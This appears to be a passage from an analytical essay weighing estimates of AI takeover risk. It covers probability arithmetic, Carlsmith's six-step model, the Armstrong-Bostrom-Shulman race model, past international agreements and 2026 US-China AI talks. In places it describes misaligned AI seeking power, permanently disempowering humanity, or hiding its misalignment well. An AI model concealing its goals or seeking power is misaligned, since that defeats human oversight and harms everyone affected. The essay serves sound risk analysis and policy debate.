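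The estimates also depend on who gives them. *AI 2040* was written by people who chose to spend their careers on these dangers, often because they already thought the risk was high. Researchers at AI conferences chose to build AI, which people who expect disaster are less likely to do. Only about 15 per cent of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part, and those most interested in the subject may have been the most likely to reply. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that are settled within months or a few years, where it is usually right to assume that nothing dramatic will happen.

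Definitions and selection don't fully explain why the estimates differ. For *AI 2040*'s Plan C, Kokotajlo puts the risk of takeover at roughly 70 per cent and Greenblatt at about 20, even though they wrote the scenario together. MacAskill puts humanity's chance of surviving the century above 80 per cent, which leaves far less room for AI takeover than Lifland's figures do. These people also disagree about how AI systems will behave and how much warning people will get.

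### Too many steps

Many low estimates of success come from listing everything that has to go right. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI evaluation company Apollo Research, said he first thought Plan A needed too many unlikely things to happen. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Hobbhahn then realized he had blamed the plan for the difficulty of the problem, since Plan A was still the best plan available.

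His first reaction reflects how probabilities multiply. Suppose a good outcome needs the United States to want a deal, China to accept it, inspections to work, the agreement to last, researchers to solve alignment, and nobody to seize power. If each of these six steps independently has a 60 per cent chance, the chance that they all succeed is 0.6⁶, or 4.7 per cent. If each has an 80 per cent chance, the result is 26 per cent, and if each has a 90 per cent chance, it is 53 per cent.

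But the steps probably aren't independent. Governments that take AI seriously enough to sign a deal are also more likely to inspect data centres properly and pay for safety research. Imagine that the world is equally likely to be competent or incompetent. In a competent world each step has a 90 per cent chance of success, and in an incompetent one 30 per cent. Each step still has a 60 per cent chance on average, but the chance that all six succeed is now

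½ × 0.9⁶ + ½ × 0.3⁶ = 26.6 per cent,

almost six times as high as before. Every success is evidence that the world is competent, so the chance of the next step rises from 60 per cent to 75, 84, 88, 89 and finally 90. Multiplying gives the right answer if each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have succeeded. People often forget to make that adjustment, and the mistake grows with the length of the list.

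A detailed story can also make a plan look more fragile than it is. *AI 2040* puts American data centres in Mongolia, but the agreement could rely on remote switches instead, so the plan doesn't fail if Mongolia refuses. Greenblatt thinks that even a partial or badly executed version would help, as long as countries can verify compliance and see one another's research. Mowshowitz adds that unlikely things happen all the time and that any detailed scenario will contain some. That is a fair defence of the story, but it doesn't make the plan's essential steps any more likely.

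### The same arithmetic applied to disaster

Multiplying the probabilities of several steps can make catastrophe look unlikely too. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI divides the path to disaster by 2070 into six steps and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Building advanced AI that plans and pursues goals becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
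| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do great damage | 65% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |
| All six | 5% |

Events since then have largely settled the first two steps. If both are treated as certain and the rest stay the same, the result is 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 10 per cent. Adding ten percentage points to each of the next three steps raises it to 18 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. Because small changes affect the total so much, the calculation is useful mainly for finding out which step two people disagree about.

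Estimates also depend on which outcome is broken into steps. Listing the requirements for a good future tends to make it seem unlikely, and the same is true of a catastrophe. Both conclusions can be right only if most of the probability lies in futures that are neither good nor catastrophic.

Humanity could also avoid a takeover in several ways. AI progress might stall, governments might ban dangerous systems, the systems might have harmless goals, or people might catch and disable any with harmful goals. If each has an independent 30 per cent chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 per cent. Holden Karnofsky's *Success without dignity* similarly argues that there is a real chance of avoiding takeover even if the groups working on the problem hardly grow in size or influence.

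If the four protections all succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one works falls from 76 to 30 per cent. A fast intelligence explosion might cause several to fail at once, because it would leave little time to pass a ban or learn to detect hidden goals.

Some steps in Plan A may also work against each other. Visible misbehaviour by AI makes governments more willing to act, as Kokotajlo's revision assumes, but it is also evidence that alignment is difficult. If AI seems well behaved, alignment may be easier, but governments have less reason to accept a slowdown. The worst case is AI that is misaligned and hides it well, because then the problem is hard and nobody sees a reason to act.

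### Disagreement about the premise

Some people give low probabilities of catastrophe because they reject the others' assumption that superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Mowshowitz quotes, is among those who reject it. He describes an "epistemic chasm" between the two sides and finds that each holds its view so intuitively that it is hard to have a useful discussion.

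Two people can give the same probability of catastrophe but disagree about how likely superintelligence is and how dangerous it would be. Suppose one thinks superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of arriving this century and a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. The other puts these chances at 50 per cent and 10 per cent. Both put the overall risk at 5 per cent. If superintelligence then looks certain to arrive soon, the first person's estimate rises to 50 per cent and the second's to 10 per cent.

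## Does a good outcome need deliberate policy?

By Lifland's estimates, the risk of AI takeover is 75 per cent in a race and 28 per cent under an agreed slowdown. Anyone who accepts figures like these already has a reason to want governments to step in. The general argument for deliberate policy doesn't need exact probabilities, though. It has four premises:

1. Competition rewards speed more than safety.
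2. Some things that a good future needs have no buyer, so markets won't supply enough of them.
3. Some mistakes may be irreversible.
4. No company or country can afford to slow down alone.

If all four are true, each company takes risks that it wouldn't choose for the world as a whole, and there may be no second chance. A good outcome then depends on luck or on someone deliberately changing the incentives. Luck could be enough, because alignment could be so easy that even careless companies manage it. The premises show that competition won't prevent disaster, but they don't show that disaster is likely.

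The claim about missing buyers is the least obvious. Suppose a safety method costs $1 billion to develop and is worth $300 million to each of ten rival companies. Together they would gain $3 billion, but no company would pay for it alone. Other goods have no customers, such as working out how to treat digital minds, or leaving distant galaxies unclaimed while people decide what to do with them. Companies and donors do pay for some safety research and philosophy, so the realistic claim is that they will pay for too little.

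### Which premise each opponent rejects

Tabarrok expects customers to pay for alignment, so he denies that competition favours speed over safety. The reader who told MacAskill that markets were the best route accepts that some goods have no buyer and wants taxes to make up for it. This reader is less opposed to deliberate policy than it seems, since a tax on AI risk would itself be a very ambitious policy.

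Narayanan and Kapoor mostly reject the premise about irreversible mistakes. They expect organizations to give AI power slowly and to keep its actions reversible. Altman relies on the same idea when he says people will correct their mistakes as they go. Models with public weights are already a small counterexample, because nobody can recall them.

Ngo's view casts doubt on the fourth premise, since leaders who fear disruption at home may slow down regardless of what the other side does. Companies have also shown some restraint. Anthropic, for example, delayed its next model by two months. But a leading company that can delay for two months on its own may not be able to delay for the 1.3 years in Bostrom's example.

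Krier could accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion, because he doubts that planners do better than a society that muddles through. So the argument needs a fifth premise, that governments can change the incentives without doing more harm than good. Its supporters often leave this premise unstated.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the claims about competition into a small mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The model has five variables:

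- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ.
- µ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If µ is small, even a weak team can win by cutting corners.
- *s* is a team's level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). This is the only thing a team chooses.
- *e* is the teams' hostility to one another, from 0 to 1.

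The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team chooses *s* to maximize its expected value, counting its own success as 1, a disaster as 0 and a rival's success as 1 − *e*. A team values a rival's success as much as its own when *e* = 0, and considers it as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Take two teams with µ = 1 and *e* = 1, and suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Both start at 90 per cent safety, so each has an even chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a percentage point, its chance of winning rises by about a point, which is worth 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.009. The cost is an extra point of risk in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, or 0.005. Cutting the corner pays, so the other team does it too. They carry on until the gain equals the cost, which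 happens at 50 per cent safety. In general, they stop at

*s* = µ / (*en*),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

The race now has a 50 per cent chance of ending in disaster, and each team has a 25 per cent chance of success. If both had kept to complete safety, each would have had a 50 per cent chance of success. Neither team can reach that outcome alone, because a team that insists on complete safety while its rival stays at 50 per cent safety has only a 12.5 per cent chance of winning.

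Adding teams usually makes this worse. With five teams, safety falls to 20 per cent. Each team starts with only a 20 per cent chance of winning, so it risks less by cutting corners, while the reward for getting ahead is as large as before.

Information can also raise the risk. Suppose both teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chooses 50 per cent safety, the second team can win by going just below 30 per cent, and at *e* = 1 it prefers that to losing. The leader has to drop to 20 per cent before the rival gives up. The leader's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so the danger is greatest when the race is close. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks because they know they are weak, and stronger teams reduce safety to stay ahead of them.

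The table gives the risk of disaster according to the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, with µ = 1.

| Teams | Hostility (*e*) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Extra teams can, however, lower the risk if skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With µ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five.

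Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing hostility by building trust, sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. They also point out that secrecy lowers the risk in their model but can make trust harder to build. AI companies now face this problem, because until they agree on a limit, publishing figures such as pretraining loss mainly shows each company how close its rivals are. Plan A combines open research with several companies at similar levels, which is close to the model's most dangerous case unless the shared limit holds.

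The model assumes that safety costs speed, so it can't count as evidence against Tabarrok, who thinks safety helps companies sell their products. It also assumes that teams know exactly how much risk they are taking and that the first powerful AI determines the outcome. Companies that underestimate the danger would cut even more corners. A race with many smaller steps would be safer, because people could learn from an early accident.

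### What made past agreements hold

| Agreement | Dates | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Montreal Protocol, on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | Signed in 1987, in force since 1989 | Every UN member joined, and use of the chemicals fell by about 99% |
| Asilomar conference, on combining DNA from different organisms | Voluntary pause from July 1974, conference in February 1975 | Most experiments resumed under safety rules, which became US guidelines in 1976 |
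| New START, on American and Russian nuclear weapons | In force from 2011 | Both sides met the limits by 2018; Russia suspended its participation in 2023; the treaty expired in February 2026 |
| Iran nuclear deal | Agreed in 2015, in effect from January 2016 | The United States left in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 |

The Montreal Protocol had the most in its favour. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and they could sell substitutes. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and in 1990 rich members agreed to help poorer ones pay for the switch. Cheating could also be detected in the air. In 2018 scientists reported unexpected emissions of one banned chemical, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell.

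AI has a similar bottleneck, since only a few companies make advanced chips. But atmospheric measurements can't detect a secret training run, and no substitute for the most capable AI would earn its makers as much. Aguirre's tool AI is meant to be a substitute. The comparison suggests that a ban on more autonomous systems would be much easier to maintain if businesses were satisfied with tool AI.

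The scientists doing the risky work had asked for the pause themselves, and it lasted only seven months before about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to end it. They matched the precautions for each type of experiment to its likely danger. The researchers belonged to a small community funded largely by public grants, so the main US funding agency could enforce the rules by withholding money. There was hardly any industry to object, whereas AI researchers mostly work for companies with billions of dollars at stake. It is also unclear how much good the rules did, because most of the experiments turned out to be less dangerous than people had feared.

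New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors can count warheads, and a country that hid a few dozen would have gained little because the other could still retaliate. A country that hid an AI project could gain far more if the project reached an intelligence explosion first. Astral Codex Ten attributes the treaty's suspension to tensions over Ukraine, which supports Kokotajlo's worry that an unrelated war could end an AI agreement.

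The Iran deal shows the limits of inspection. Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was complying, but a new American president who disliked the deal was able to leave it because the Senate had never ratified it as a treaty. Plan A would have to survive at least two American presidential elections between 2029 and 2040. This is a good reason to pass domestic laws first, as Kokotajlo now prefers, since a president can't repeal a law alone.

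Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but the one agreement that lasted became easier to keep as substitutes improved. An AI agreement would become harder to keep, because better chips and algorithms would make the banned systems more tempting every year. That favours Plan A's rising ceiling over a complete halt, at least if the ceiling rises fast enough to keep countries in the agreement and slowly enough to be safe.

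### How deliberate policy could make things worse

Astral Codex Ten supports Plan A but considers blocking technology one of the worst bets in history. Blocking a little technology causes poverty and deaths that progress would have prevented, and blocking a lot can leave a whole civilization pessimistic and fighting over what it already has. Telling governments to do it only when they have a good reason doesn't help much, because everyone who wants to stop a technology believes their case is the exception.

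Policy can also entrench a bad regime. An authority that can find and stop every dangerous training run has many of the powers of surveillance and enforcement that a dictator would want, and it could use a crisis as an excuse to stay in power.

Rules can also lock in mistakes. The rules that followed Asilomar were stricter than necessary, but they were guidelines that an agency could rewrite, and it began to relax them within a few years. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives the United States and China each a veto. If its limits proved too strict or too loose, either country might be able to block a correction.

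Planners may even cause the outcome they fear. Ngo gives the example of the mathematician John von Neumann, whose family said he favoured a preventive war against the Soviet Union. The two superpowers muddled through the Cold War without one. Ngo thinks people who treat a race with China as inevitable are making a similar mistake.

Whether these dangers outweigh the benefits depends on the default risk. Suppose a policy would halve the risk of an AI catastrophe but add a 3 per cent chance of a permanent dictatorship. Two people could agree on those effects and still disagree about whether to adopt the policy. Someone who puts the default risk at 5 per cent would expect the policy to remove 2.5 percentage points of risk and add 3, which does more harm than good. Someone who puts the default risk at 50 per cent would expect it to remove 25 points and add the same 3.

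Rejecting every plan is risky too. Astral Codex Ten cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready shapes what follows. A government without a plan might still act in a crisis, but it would act in a panic and with less thought about how to undo its decisions. The safest policies to adopt early are therefore those that create the ability to slow AI development without yet slowing it.

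### What employees and governments did in 2026

In July, employees of leading AI companies asked for that ability in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They want the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They don't ask anyone to slow down yet. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported 1,134 signatures on 28 July, and the total later reached 1,171. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

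The signers say that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Their claim is useful evidence for the fourth premise because they are describing their own workplaces. The letter is weaker evidence about the size of the danger, since employees who aren't worried had little reason to sign. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Asilomar's scientists did roughly that, but they weren't competing to be first with a product.

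Governments began with talks. Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation at a summit in May, and Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the next round as the first US–China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration. When Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, the two leaders agreed to create a permanent AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the official Chinese list of eight outcomes, with this agreement seventh.

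CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to reveal.

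The dialogue was due to meet by November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik on 11 November, quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the two countries had launched it. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump also said some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

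The most specific result concerned weapons, and Bessent described it in two ways. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first says that people should be involved in any military decision AI makes, then that no major operation should begin without a human being involved. Under the second version, an AI system might be free to run a minor operation by itself. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) notes that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

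On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, a new US chip rule took effect. Companies now need a licence to use advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). Chinese developers had been renting abroad the chips they couldn't import. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely.

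The chip rule is deliberate policy, but its purpose is to keep the United States ahead. In the race model, a larger lead allows the leader to be more careful, but greater hostility makes it less so. If the rule doubled the American lead from 0.2 to 0.4 but also raised hostility, *e*, from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety would stay at 40 per cent. The rule also does nothing about competition among American companies, which were within about two months of one another in 2025.

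Together, these measures depart only slightly from the default trajectory. The two governments have agreed to talk, but not to limit what any company may train or how quickly it may use one model to build the next. Amodei's proposed legislation would set such limits in the United States, but so far it is only an outline.

The incident channel may be more useful than it looks, because under any later agreement the US and China would need a quick way to ask each other about a suspicious training run. Some people have compared it to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which opened in 1963, nine years before the US and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their long-range missiles. At the same pace, the first US–China limits on AI would come in 2035. The AI Futures Project expects AI to match the best human AI researchers about eight years before that.
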